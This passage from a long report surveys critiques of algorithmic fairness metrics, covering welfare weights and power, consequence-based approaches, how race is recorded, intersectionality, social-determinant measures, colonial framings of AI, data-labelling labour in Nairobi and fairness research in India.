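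The jail times also depend on the doubtful assumption that a defendant's score is unrelated to anything else that affects jail time, once race, sex, age, charge and criminal record are taken into account. In slides on the same work, *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, Abebe and Kasy (2021) call this assumption "Not credible, but useful for illustration". The exercise shows how such an audit would work, but it is poor evidence of how COMPAS affected anyone's sentence.

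### Do welfare weights measure power?

The other alternative concerns power. Economists often judge a policy by adding up people's gains after multiplying each gain by a welfare weight, which expresses how much one more unit for that person counts. Someone who cares most about the poor would give them the largest weights. Kasy and Abebe run this calculation backwards. They start from the decisions and ask which weights would make those decisions the best available. If ω is a person's weight, then

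W = 1 implies ω > c / (expected gain from a favourable decision)

W = 0 implies ω < c / (expected gain from a favourable decision)

Suppose a loan costs 5 units to provide, an approved applicant gains 10 units from it, and a refused applicant would have gained 20. These decisions make sense only if the approved applicant's gain has a weight above 0.5 and the refused applicant's gain has a weight below 0.25.

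*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) uses a similar inversion to recover the weights that a classifier implies. Even an ordinary objective function implies a set of weights. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a model trained for average accuracy counts everyone equally, which is itself a view about how to distribute value.

Kasy and Abebe suggest reading the weights as one measure of people's "effective social power", although earlier in the same paper they describe welfare weights as reflecting preferences about distribution. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) applies the same kind of inference to social programmes and treats the results as the programmes' values.

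The mathematics fits either reading, but reading the weights as power has awkward consequences. A charity that reserves its places for the poorest applicants implicitly gives large weights to people who may have no say in how it operates. The lender's shareholders control it but get no weight unless they apply for a loan.

The formula also assumes that every favourable decision costs the same, but the lender expects to earn 0.3 units on a high-band loan and lose 3.2 on a low-band one. An analyst using the formula could conclude that the lender cares less about low-band applicants, when it may not care about any applicant's welfare. The weights are better understood as describing whose gains the decisions favour. Evidence of power would have to come from elsewhere, such as whether the weights changed after borrowers won seats on the lender's board.

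### Who chooses the objective

In later work, Kasy relies less on inferred weights and asks directly who sets the goal. The 2024 review calls replacing the interests of disadvantaged groups with those of owners a "remarkably successful, ideological sleight of hand". Kasy does not dismiss research on bias, since biased predictions may help produce inequality, but would judge an algorithm by how it affects the welfare of the people subject to it, perhaps with some weight for the decision-maker's profit.

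*The Means of Prediction* (Kasy, 2025) extends the argument to AI in general. Kasy argues that whoever controls the "means of prediction", which are the data, computing infrastructure, expertise and energy needed to build a system, usually chooses the quantity it maximises. If an insurer's algorithm screens out people who are likely to become chronically ill, it is working as the insurer intended, so better engineering will not help those people. Kasy proposes democratic control over the objectives of AI systems.

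In a review of the book, the economist David Autor (2026) largely agrees with the argument but observes that Kasy does not fully address whether it is specific to AI or applies to concentrated corporate power generally. Much of it seems to apply generally, since a human loan officer told to maximise profit would leave the same gap in approvals. Autor thinks AI differs because of the data. Companies have taken control of material that the public created, much as landowners once enclosed common land. Because a model learns patterns across people, individuals who withhold their own records do little to prevent it from making predictions about them.

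In *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, Tao (2026) argues that Kasy may understate technical questions such as explainability. Kasy holds that the public mainly needs an explanation of what a system maximises. Such an explanation would help people challenge a lender's target, but an applicant with a wrongly recorded default would still need to know why the lender refused the loan.

Changing the objective also has a limited effect by itself. If borrowers took over the two-group lender and wanted it only to break even, its 360 units of profit would cover the expected losses on 112 low-band loans. If all of these went to group B, that group's approval rate would rise from 40% to 51%, still well below group A's 80%, and about 67 of the new borrowers would default. The new owners would have to change the loan terms or find money elsewhere to raise the rate much further.

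### Weighing consequences without shifting control

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) rejects metrics as constraints without asking anyone to give up control. It argues that enforcing fairness criteria often harms the people the criteria are meant to protect, and that designers should instead weigh the consequences of each policy.

They simulated a college with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them. Its admissions committee wants students who are well prepared and more students from a group with fewer educational opportunities. They tested five causal definitions of fairness, including a version of equalized odds based on whether applicants would graduate if admitted. In every case, the committee could have admitted a class that was both better prepared and more diverse if it had not had to satisfy the definition. They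 proved a similar result for ordinary equalized odds under broad conditions. The result does not extend to demographic parity, since a policy that satisfies it can sometimes be one of the best available trade-offs between preparation and diversity.

Their most striking example uses data modelled on a real hospital's patients. A care programme has room for about 1,000 of nearly 50,000 people. Selecting those most likely to have high medical costs, a questionable target, would enrol 205 Black patients. Equalizing false-negative rates would reduce that number to 113 and would also enrol slightly fewer patients who turned out to have high costs. Black patients in the data were more likely to have high costs, so the unconstrained rule already missed a smaller share of those who did. Among women aged 25 to 34, the pattern was reversed, and the same constraint increased Black enrolment. Because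 the effect depends on the population, there is good reason to check who gains before enforcing a metric.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues share Kasy's focus on consequences but draw different conclusions from it. They recommend that designers list the competing goals, calculate the trade-off where they can, and then choose. They suggest borrowing from the democratic methods legislatures use to make policy, and cite surveys that asked Americans how to balance competing goals in government benefit programmes. They do not ask who should own the system or make the final decision.

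For a public agency, this difference may be small, because the agency already answers to elected officials and has to justify its choices. A private lender can read the same survey and keep its target. An example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues also shows how easily profit can become the standard again. A bank that wants to exclude Black applicants could score people by postcode alone. Because Black and white applicants within a postcode repay at similar rates, the scores could be calibrated and still lead the bank to refuse nearly all Black applicants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call this discrimination and point out that the bank loses money by refusing creditworthy people. That reason would not apply to a bank that used all its data and refused many Black applicants profitably. They could still fault such a bank under their broader approach, which also considers a lender's effects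 on community development, but the approach gives the bank no incentive to change.

Under Kasy's proposal, whoever gains control must still choose between competing goals. Card and Smith also criticise fairness metrics on the basis of outcomes, but in *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) they concede that uncertainty, subjectivity and the difficulty of combining different people's interests may leave no workable way to choose.

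Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, avoid the conflict by making the reduction of a disparity the objective. Their method looks for the best places to intervene, and they demonstrate it in a hypothetical case study of funding for New York City's public schools. The method assumes that the decision-maker wants to reduce the disparity. Kasy doubts that private companies can pursue that goal when it would reduce their profits, whatever their engineers and managers would prefer.

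## What group categories leave out

A lender that wants to reduce a racial disparity has to decide who belongs to which race. Every comparison so far has relied on a variable G that puts each person in group A or group B. In real data, someone had to enter that value for each person.

### How race becomes a column

Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, examined the race labels in the data behind the COMPAS dispute. The sheriff's records in Broward County listed defendants as Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other. A journalist who worked on the ProPublica analysis told them that he did not know how the county had assigned these labels. Police forces differ in whether they use a person's own answer, state records or an officer's impression, and a person's recorded race can change even within one jurisdiction.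 According to Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences*, many companies ask people directly and get incomplete or unreliable answers, while others guess from proxies.

Mistakes in the group column can hide part of a disparity. If clerks mislabelled 200 people at random in each of the hypothetical lender's two groups, its approval rates would appear to be 72% and 48% instead of the true 80% and 40%.

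More careful records would solve only part of the problem, because "race" can mean several things. Hanna and colleagues distinguish a person's sense of identity, the box they tick on a form, the race other people see, the race they think other people see, and physical features such as skin colour. An auditor checking whether interviewers discriminate would want to know what race the interviewers saw, while a researcher studying voting might prefer people's own descriptions. A person's recorded race can also depend on the outcome under study. Survey research cited by Hanna and colleagues suggests that people may describe themselves as a different race after losing a job or going to prison.

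Critics mainly object that a column in a dataset presents race as a fixed trait, like height. They see race as a social relation that institutions created by ranking people and still maintain. Fairness metrics do not capture that ranking. All four criteria in this report's first section give the same result if the labels A and B are swapped, so they cannot show which group has historically been disadvantaged.

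Hanna and colleagues recommend studying racism as well as race, as many public health researchers now do. They cite a review of 13 US jurisdictions with predictive policing systems. In nine, the systems used data that police had recorded while under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. This is a reason to distrust those systems even before comparing their outputs by race.

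These critics do not want to remove race from the data. Societies invented racial categories, but race still affects how people are treated, and reporting a system's results by group can reveal those effects. The critique applies most strongly to defining fairness as equality between the groups.

### The limits of antidiscrimination thinking

Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, argues that work on algorithms has inherited three limits from US antidiscrimination law. First, courts have tended to look for a blameworthy person whose conduct directly caused a harm. Engineers now look for bad data or a bad algorithm, which likewise reduces a social problem to one faulty part. Second, courts have tended to consider one trait at a time and to ask who is disadvantaged, without examining how institutions produce advantages for everyone else. Third, antidiscrimination thinking concentrates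 on rights, opportunities and resources. Hoffmann argues that this misses attacks on dignity, such as degrading search results about Black girls, which money does not repair.

Hoffmann criticises equal error rates. Two groups may face the same risk of a false accusation, but people with time and money can contest one more easily. An auditor could weight each error by the damage it does, although this would require information about people's lives that few decision-makers collect.

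US law also recognises disparate impact, which does not require proof of intent, so the charge about blameworthy actors seems too broad at first. Hoffmann answers that people can look for a single defective mechanism even when they are not looking for someone to blame. Many technical repairs fit this description, but they can still be useful. A hospital that finds a bad data source should replace it even if other causes remain. Hoffmann presents the three limits as a starting point for further work and does not claim that they are insurmountable.

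### Intersections of traits and of oppressions

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989. She had studied employment cases that Black women lost partly because courts compared them with Black men or white women, each of whom had an advantage that Black women lacked.

A metric that compares groups by race and by sex separately can miss discrimination against people who share both traits. Suppose an employer has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women among its applicants, and hires every Black man, every white woman and no one else. It hires half of each race and half of each sex, so it satisfies demographic parity on both traits while rejecting every Black woman. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering.

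The usual remedy is to test every combination of traits. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) points out that if selection rates are equal across all the combinations, they are also equal on each trait alone. Testing combinations has also exposed serious faults in commercial systems that classify people's gender from photographs. In a well-known study, their error rates were between 20.8% and 34.7% for women with darker skin and between 0.7% and 12% for men with darker skin.

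*Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) welcomes attention to subgroups but argues that this approach misreads intersectionality. Crenshaw and other Black feminists were concerned with how systems such as racism and sexism work together. Kong cites Crenshaw's research on domestic violence, in which many women of colour could not leave an abusive partner because of poverty, childcare, biased employers and a lack of services in their language. Dividing the women into finer groups would not provide any of those services. Kong traces the errors with the photographs to datasets made up mostly of white and male faces, development teams with few Black women, and badly paid data workers with little power to question instructions.

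Kong also sees a dilemma in deciding which subgroups to count. Thirty yes-or-no traits produce more than a billion combinations, most of them with few members or none. If researchers keep only the subgroups large enough to measure, they may exclude people whom discrimination has kept out of the data. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) accepts that limiting subgroups this way risks repeating the gerrymandering it is supposed to prevent.

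Better statistics can help with small groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) replaces fixed thresholds with tests that adapt to a group's size and flag when there is too little data to draw a conclusion. This prevents false alarms, but it leaves the smallest groups without a result.

Kong's dilemma is weaker than the argument about oppression, because researchers can choose subgroups for historical as well as statistical reasons. For example, a history of exclusion is a good reason to check results for Black women rather than for left-handed graduates of one university. Kong's better point is that some categories are missing from the data. If an airport scanner's operator can select only "male" or "female", the scanner can repeatedly flag a nonbinary traveller, but no one can calculate a false-alarm rate for nonbinary travellers because the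 system does not record them as a group.

Kong's own remedy still depends on group categories. In a hypothetical example, a philosophy programme has 30 white male and three Black female applicants. Equal admission rates would bring in ten white men and one Black woman, preserving the existing imbalance, so Kong suggests admitting two or all three of the women. This changes the distribution between the groups but keeps the groups themselves. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still uses the narrower reading of intersectionality, describing it as a matter of how protected attributes interact.

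### Measuring places

Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, propose adding a different kind of column. A social determinant, such as school funding, describes a place or institution, and everyone there shares its value. Their definition has three conditions:

1. The variable describes a context, such as a neighbourhood, school or jurisdiction, and not an individual.
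2. Social forces such as public investment or institutional policy substantially shape how it varies between contexts.
3. If it summarises data about individuals, the boundaries of the context do not come from those individuals' characteristics.

They apply the conditions to five variables that history has entangled:

| Variable | Conditions it meets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Race of an applicant | Fails the first | Sensitive attribute |
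| Zip code | First and third only | Not a social determinant |
| Racial composition of a redlined district | First and second only | Proxy for a sensitive attribute |
| Racial composition of a zip code area | All three | Social determinant |
| School funding per pupil in a zip code area | All three | Social determinant |

A "sensitive attribute" is a personal trait, such as race, that defines a protected group. A zip code does not qualify because it is only an administrative label for an area, though a government can improve the schools in that area.

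The third condition rules out the racial composition of a redlined district because the mapmakers drew the district around its residents' race. Yet drawing such boundaries was one of the ways officials created the injustice. An auditor who followed the definition strictly would need another way to study boundaries drawn to exclude people.

### A racial quota in two regions

Tang and colleagues use a model of college admissions to show how a remedy defined by race can create a new disadvantage. In the model, applicants come from a rich region and a poor region, with minority applicants relatively concentrated in the poor one. Applicants from the rich region tend to score higher, but race makes no difference to scores within each region. The college reserves a larger share of places for minority applicants than their share of the applicant pool.

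Suppose 200 minority and 800 majority applicants compete for 240 places, and the college reserves 80 for the minority group. It then admits 40% of minority applicants and 20% of majority applicants. The proof also assumes that, within each racial group, the college admits the same share from both regions. Here are two possible sets of scores:

| Share of applicants scoring at least | Poor region | Rich region, small gap | Rich region, large gap |
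|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 12% | 20% | 40% |
| 80 | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| 70 | 30% | 40% | 75% |

A majority applicant from the poor region has to be in the top 20% there, which takes a score of 80. A minority applicant from the rich region has to be in the top 40% there. If the gap between the regions is small, that takes a score of 70, so the applicant from the poor region faces the higher bar. If the gap is large, it takes a 90, so the applicant from the rich region does.

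The quota lowers the bar for the minority applicant, while competition from well-prepared neighbours raises it. As the regions become more equal, the effect of competition shrinks and the quota's effect outweighs it. Tang and colleagues call this a paradox because the quota becomes more likely to do this harm as structural conditions improve.

Let R(s) and P(s) be the shares of applicants from the rich and poor regions who score at least s, and let m and j be the admission rates for minority and majority applicants. The theorem says that the majority applicant from the poor region must face the higher bar unless

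max over s of R(s) / P(s) ≥ m / j

In the example, m / j is 2. The ratio on the left never exceeds 1.67 at the scores shown when the gap is small, but it exceeds 3 when the gap is large. Meeting the condition makes it possible to avoid the harm but does not guarantee it. A bigger quota raises m / j, which makes the condition harder to meet.

The paradox depends on the assumption about equal shares from each region. If the college instead used one cutoff for each racial group, the quota would require a lower cutoff for minority applicants because they are more concentrated in the poor region. A majority applicant from the poor region would then face a higher cutoff than a minority applicant from the rich region, however large the regional gap was. The harm is therefore more common than the theorem suggests, but its link to small gaps depends on the equal-shares rule.

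Whether the higher bar is unjust also depends on the model's assumption that region is the only source of disadvantage. Tang and colleagues acknowledge leaving out discrimination within a region or school. If a rich region's schools treat minority pupils worse, a lower bar for those pupils may be justified.

US colleges could not adopt this policy today because the Supreme Court rejected strict racial quotas in 1978 and effectively banned race-conscious admissions in 2023. Tang and colleagues also model plans that admit the top students from every high school, as Texas does. They find that these plans move places from the rich region to the poor one regardless of race.

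### Incomes and breast screening

The first real-world example uses 2023 census data from California and an index that ranks areas by socioeconomic deprivation. African American women had a median annual income of $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. A metric that treated them as one intersectional group would miss these differences. The figures do not show how much the areas reduced anyone's income, because women who earn more can afford to live in better-off areas and the index will rank low-income areas as more deprived.

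Tang and colleagues also trained models to predict income from census data and enforced demographic parity by race. In one model, the largest gap between racial groups fell from 14.8 percentage points to 2.5. But within the most deprived areas the gap was still 12.9 points, even though the model had the deprivation index as an input.

The medical example covers about 54,000 screening mammograms from around 45,000 patients at OSF HealthCare, an Illinois-based health system, between 2012 and 2022. On average, white women in the poorer areas had their first screening more than three years later than white women in the richer areas, and the medians differed by nearly five years. The system used the same screening guideline everywhere. Tang and colleagues consider the gap consistent with barriers such as poor transport and limited access to care.

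They then simulated 100,000 people in each region, using national cancer rates to determine whether and when each person developed breast cancer. In the comparison they highlight, all 10,000 new screenings went to the poor region. The simulation produced 1,367 early detections when the ages at first screening followed that region's existing pattern, and 1,461, about 7% more, when the ages followed the rich region's pattern.

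Tang and colleagues warn against reading this result as a causal claim about structural barriers, because the simulation leaves out much of how cancer develops, including genetic factors. It was also nearly inevitable that earlier screening would produce more early detections, because the simulation counts a detection as early if the first screening comes no later than the cancer. The simulation gives a rough idea of how much earlier screening might help, but it does not test whether better transport or more clinics would lead to earlier screening.

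### Is place just another attribute?

An auditor can compare areas by deprivation score with the same arithmetic used to compare races. Tang and colleagues propose such a comparison, "Social Determinant Parity", a counterpart to demographic parity that compares outcomes across levels of deprivation or access to services. They argue that its purpose is different, because it should help people find conditions to change. A gap between well-funded and badly funded schools suggests a possible remedy, while a gap between races does not. But this argument holds only if someone who controls school funding acts on the result. A lender that used the comparison only to adjust its approvals would be treating place as it had treated race.

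Another reply is that causal fairness models already include social conditions. These models diagram the causes of a decision, with arrows running, for example, from race to education and from education to the loan decision. The analyst then asks whether the decision would have changed if the applicant had been of a different race. Some scholars whom Hanna and colleagues cite find this question incoherent, because race shapes so much of a person's life that it could not change while everything else about the person stayed the same.

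Tang and colleagues make a more practical objection. In a causal model, an arrow from race to education may stand for school funding, neighbourhood wealth and much else, but changing a person's race in the model is not the same as changing any of those things. A school board could not work out what to fund from an estimate that race lowers graduation by ten percentage points. Standard models also assume that what happens to one person does not affect another, but raising many residents' incomes changes the neighbourhood for everyone. These objections are to models that describe only individuals. Tang and colleagues call for causal models with a separate layer for communities, and they say their proposal does not conflict in principle with causal fairness research.

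The most serious worry is that attention to place can hide discrimination by race. A lender might serve two areas, each with 500 Black and 500 white applicants, and approve 50% of the Black applicants and 70% of the white ones in both. The approval rate would be 60% in each area, so the lender would pass a test that compares only places. A lender could also use neighbourhood conditions as a lawful-looking substitute for race.

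Tang and colleagues recognise the second danger, which they call proxy laundering. They recommend measuring how closely a determinant tracks race, recalculating it with different boundaries, documenting the social process behind it, and normally using it only to audit contexts, not to decide about individuals. The last safeguard is the strongest because it keeps the variable out of the applicant's score. The first is harder to apply because an accurate measure of conditions in the neighbourhoods most shaped by racial exclusion will often track race closely, so the check may flag the variables an auditor needs. Tang and colleagues allow such a variable if the auditor explicitly justifies it.

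These checks also require data on race, which may become harder to get in the United States. Banks and colleagues (2026) describe how the federal government has rolled back disparate-impact rules since April 2025 and moved to erase data needed to detect discrimination. If audits by place then replaced audits by race, no one could tell whether the lender in the example was treating Black and white neighbours differently.

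Measuring structure answers part of the critique. It shows differences within a racial group and hardships that several groups share, and it draws attention to conditions that institutions can change. Some indices also measure concentrations of privilege, which can address Hoffmann's complaint about ignoring advantage. But a deprivation score reduces a history to a number, without recording who set the school budget, who benefited from it or whether residents had any say. Kong and, before her, Young wanted to examine these relations of power. Defining fairness as equal outcomes across deprivation levels would repeat the habit the proposal is meant to correct. The scores are better used to decide where to investigate. In the screening data, that would mean finding out why women in the poorer areas came in later, including by asking them.

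## The argument that AI continues colonial relations

A fairness metric usually compares groups of applicants, defendants or patients within one country. This comparison leaves out the worker in Nairobi who labelled the system's training data and governments that had no say in the rules for such systems. Some critics argue that AI companies' dealings with these people and countries continue relations that began under European colonial rule. There is fairly good evidence about who gains and who loses, but weaker evidence that colonial history explains the pattern.

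### Colonialism and coloniality

The argument's central term, coloniality, comes from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality* (Quijano, 2007) describes colonialism as the direct political, social and cultural domination of conquered peoples by Europeans. Colonialism has ended in most places as a formal system of rule, but coloniality, the pattern of power it created, has outlasted it. Quijano calls coloniality the most general form of domination in the world today, though he grants that it does not account for every kind of exploitation.

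In Quijano's account, race is the foundation of colonial relations. Colonisers sorted people into "whites", "Indians", "Negroes" and other categories and assigned work by category, so some people earned wages while others were serfs or slaves. Later generations took the categories for facts of nature, as doctors did when they adjusted lung-test results by race. Hanna and colleagues raised a similar objection to treating race as a column in a dataset, but Quijano applies it to the worldwide division of labour.

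Coloniality also concerns knowledge. Colonisers first suppressed conquered peoples' ways of producing knowledge, then taught some of those people European ways, which became a route to power. In the European model, as Quijano describes it, a rational subject studies an object, and Europeans treated other peoples as the objects. Critics of AI see the same arrangement when companies in one part of the world collect data about people in another and decide what the data mean.

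### Who takes what from whom

In *Data colonialism* (2018), the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias extend the idea to data. They argue that companies appropriate human life by turning everyday activity into data from which they can profit. Colonisers claimed that land belonged to nobody, and companies similarly describe data as a raw material that is there for the taking. Couldry and Mejias think the two share a function, which is to take resources on a vast scale and make this seem normal, but they do not accuse companies of colonial violence. The companies operate from China as well as the United States, and they take data from people in rich countries as well as poor ones.

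Couldry and Mejias's objection does not depend on unequal treatment. It would still apply to a platform that collected the same data from every user, even though that platform would pass any parity test.

The comparison with land has a weak point, however. A farmer who loses a field can no longer plant it, but people whose messages a company copies still have them. They lose any share in the profits and control over how others use the information. That loss differs from conquest, though it can matter a great deal, particularly when the company uses the information against them.

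*Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (Birhane, 2020) makes the narrower claim that traditional colonialism relied on states and physical force, whereas algorithmic colonialism relies on Western technology monopolies in pursuit of profit. These companies take data about Africans' behaviour, such as the data digital lenders now use to score borrowers. They also take the software market from local developers and assume the authority to define a society's problems. In 2016, for instance, Facebook announced that it was mapping the population of most of Africa using satellite images. Birhane objects that the company appointed itself an authority on where Africans live.

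Birhane's examples do not all support the charge of colonialism equally well. Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses, which shows dependence, but a country can come to depend on imports without being forced to. Research on breast cancer found that mammography is a poor way to reduce deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients tend to be younger and to arrive with advanced disease. This is a good reason to test imported medical systems locally, whether or not they come from a country with a colonial past.

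| Account | Who takes | What they take | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quijano | European rulers, then mainly Western ruling groups | Labour, products and knowledge | Peoples whom Europeans colonised |
| Couldry and Mejias | Technology companies, chiefly American and Chinese | Data about everyday life | Users of digital systems everywhere |
| Birhane | Western technology monopolies | Data, software markets and the authority to define problems | People and developers in Africa |

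### Predicting the abuse of Māori children

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020), written by two researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and one at Oxford, sorts such cases into three kinds. Algorithmic oppression occurs when automated systems extend the unjust power of one social group over another. Algorithmic exploitation occurs when institutions use unfair means to take advantage of people and only the institutions benefit. Algorithmic dispossession occurs when policies concentrate power, assets or rights in a minority and deprive the majority of them.

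Mohamed and colleagues include a New Zealand project to predict child abuse among their examples of oppression. Researchers used benefit and child-protection records to build a model that estimated which young children would be maltreated. Mohamed and colleagues say the government initially targeted Māori, who have long experienced institutional racism, so they also list the project under exploitation, as an experiment on a vulnerable population.

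The model was trained to predict official findings of maltreatment. Like the arrests in the COMPAS data, these findings depend partly on whom officials watch, so a model that learns from them can send an agency back to the same families. Equal error rates between Māori and other families would not reveal this.

The colonial argument also concerns authority. In 2021 the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown, linked the high rate at which the state removes Māori children from their families with the Crown's intrusion on Māori authority over their own homes. If the Tribunal is right, giving the state a more accurate model would not address the main grievance.

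The project is weaker evidence of actual harm, because the model never went into routine use. In 2015 the responsible minister, Anne Tolley, stopped a proposed study that would have scored newborn babies and then observed what happened to them, objecting that they were not lab rats. The case shows how a predictive system could extend an old injustice, but also that a government can reject such a system.

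### Labelling and moderation in Nairobi

To train many AI systems, companies need people to label examples, for instance by marking which sentences describe violence. Social media companies also need content moderators to review reported posts and decide which to remove. The outsourcing company Sama has employed people in Nairobi for both kinds of work.

Time magazine reported in 2023 that Sama's workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. OpenAI's contract with Sama set a price of $12.50 an hour, of which the workers received between 11% and 16%. Sama replied that the price also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference was profit without seeing Sama's accounts.

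Most of the legal disputes concern moderators. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) traces them to May 2022, when the former Facebook moderator Daniel Motaung sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, over working conditions. Another 43 moderators brought their own case. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) describes a claim that averages 120 million Kenyan shillings per person. The allegations include intimidation and the dismissal of workers who did not comply. *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* (Nabiswa) reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability. In November 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) described accountability for the moderators' mental health as still in dispute.

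Kenyan courts have made it harder for companies to avoid legal responsibility by outsourcing work. In April 2025 the High Court refused to strike out a petition alleging that Meta's algorithms amplified hatred during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that Meta denied the court's jurisdiction because it had not registered in Kenya. The court held that the moderation centre in Nairobi was enough to give it jurisdiction. Omelo and Nyarianya, in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, report another ruling that allows outsourced workers to join unions and benefit from collective agreements.

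These rights protect workers less if the client can leave. More than a thousand people lost their jobs when a single client, Meta, ended its contract with Sama, although Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried to keep the work.

Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that such work brings income and flexibility, but object to the very low pay and the lack of protection. No fairness metric measures either problem, so a classifier can have equal error rates for every group of users whatever its labellers earned. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) points out that the tests also depend on the same kind of labour, because someone has to write and label the test cases.

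### Rules that poorer countries did not write

Mohamed and colleagues use international rule-making as their example of dispossession. They cite a 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines which found that Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in the debate. That same year, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a G20 declaration on data flows, because they felt it did not reflect their priorities. The worry is that the first rules will become the standard, because once companies have designed their products around them, a country with other needs will find it expensive to ask for something different.

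The imbalance persisted after 2020. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a United Nations advisory body, examined seven leading initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 took part in none. In August 2025, the General Assembly responded by creating a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue open to every member state. The Dialogue lets poorer countries join the discussion but gives them no power to make decisions.

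"Dispossession" describes this situation only loosely, because India, Indonesia and South Africa kept the power to make their own data laws and used it when they refused to sign. They lacked influence over a standard that others might adopt. The word would fit better if a country had given up an existing power, for example by signing a trade agreement that stopped it from requiring companies to store data locally.

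### Fairness in India

*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) is the most detailed study of what happens to fairness methods outside the West. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, all at Google, interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who had worked with marginalised communities or on social justice for 10 to 30 years. They also analysed how news reports, policy documents and community media described the algorithms that India had introduced since 2009.

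Their first finding was that the data often left people out. Half of the population had no internet access, and most of that half were women, rural residents or Adivasis, the indigenous peoples of South Asia. Fairness metrics may not measure this exclusion. Suppose a lender can score the phone records of 700 out of 1,000 men and 300 out of 1,000 women, and approves half of the people it scores in each group. It satisfies demographic parity among those people, but 35% of all the men get a loan and only 15% of all the women.

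The data also misrepresented the people it included. Male heads of household often answered surveys on behalf of women. Some women borrowed in male relatives' names to avoid bias in credit scoring, then repaid the loans themselves. Suppose a lender records 350 loans to men, but women took out and repaid 100 of them. If men repaid 200 of the other 250, their true repayment rate is 80%, but the records show 86% (300 of 350). The women earn no credit history. Calibration and equalized odds would both be measured against these records as if they were correct.

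Caste and religion raise problems that American methods were not designed for. Caste is a ranked social identity that people inherit, and Dalits, the lowest-ranked group, make up about 17% of India's population. A surname, an occupation or spending on beef or pork can reveal caste or religion. An Indian postcode often reveals less than an American one, because slums and expensive houses may share it. Auditors will struggle to compare groups directly because officials publish few figures by caste or religion. Recording caste in a model also carries risks.

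Ideas of fairness also differ between India and the US. India's constitution provides for "reservations", which set aside places for groups that have suffered long subordination, and nearly all the interviewees discussed them as a possible technique for algorithms. Strict quotas are thus a familiar form of justice in India, though US colleges may not use them.

People wronged by a system often had no way to complain. A blind passenger booked a taxi through an app and chose electronic payment, but the driver insisted on cash and drove off. The interviewee who told the story said there was no way to report it. Welfare recipients could once ask a local official why a payment had stopped, but when a central server made the decision, they did not know whom to ask.

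For these reasons, Sambasivan and colleagues warn that adapting only a model's fairness to India can be "window dressing". If a company added caste and religion to its audit and equalized every error rate, people without phones would still be missing from the data, the women's repayments would still count as men's, and the passenger would still have nobody to call. The interviewees also described most of the engineers as men from privileged castes and classes, with little experience of the lives their systems affected. The audit would make the company look responsible without narrowing the gap between its engineers and those people. Sambasivan and colleagues do want researchers to adapt metrics to India, but alongside work on data, complaints and public scrutiny.

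The study's interviewees were experts who spoke about affected communities, so their accounts show how systems can fail but not how often. Internet access has spread since 2021, which may have reduced some of the gaps in the data.

### Western assumptions in fairness tests

Fairness researchers had paid little attention to such settings. Sambasivan and colleagues looked at 138 papers from the field's leading conference in 2019 and 2020 and found only one that engaged substantially with a non-Western country. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Birhane, Ruane and colleagues analysed 526 papers from two conferences between 2018 and 2021 and judged that their treatment of harm to marginalised groups was shallow.

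More recent work finds similar assumptions in tests for newer AI systems. Branford and Kraft describe an analysis of 20 sets of questions that developers use to test language models. Several sets had too many questions about men and Western places, and elite Western institutions had created most of the popular sets. A model can therefore score well on "facts about the world" even if it knows much less about most of the world's population.

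In *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to fairness metrics. They argue that evaluators use Western categories, often treat the majority's results as the standard, and then present a good score as universal progress. Even transparency can conflict with local values, because some communities own knowledge that they do not want to disclose. Evaluators also assume that people want a system once it works well, but Barcomb and colleagues think communities should be able to refuse it altogether.

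The paper proposes a research programme and offers no new data, and its claim about metrics is too broad. An auditor can use caste as the group variable as easily as race, and the impossibility theorems hold in Delhi as they do in Florida. But the choice of groups and outcomes is harder to transfer from one place to another, as is the assumption that each record describes one person.

The institutions that act on a bad result may also be missing. Sambasivan and colleagues attribute American bans on facial recognition partly to public data, an active press, and companies and legislators that responded to evidence of bias. Police in Delhi used facial recognition to help arrest protesters in 2020, and an official defended the software by saying it "does not see faith". Researchers had little access to data that could test this claim.

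### What economic history shows

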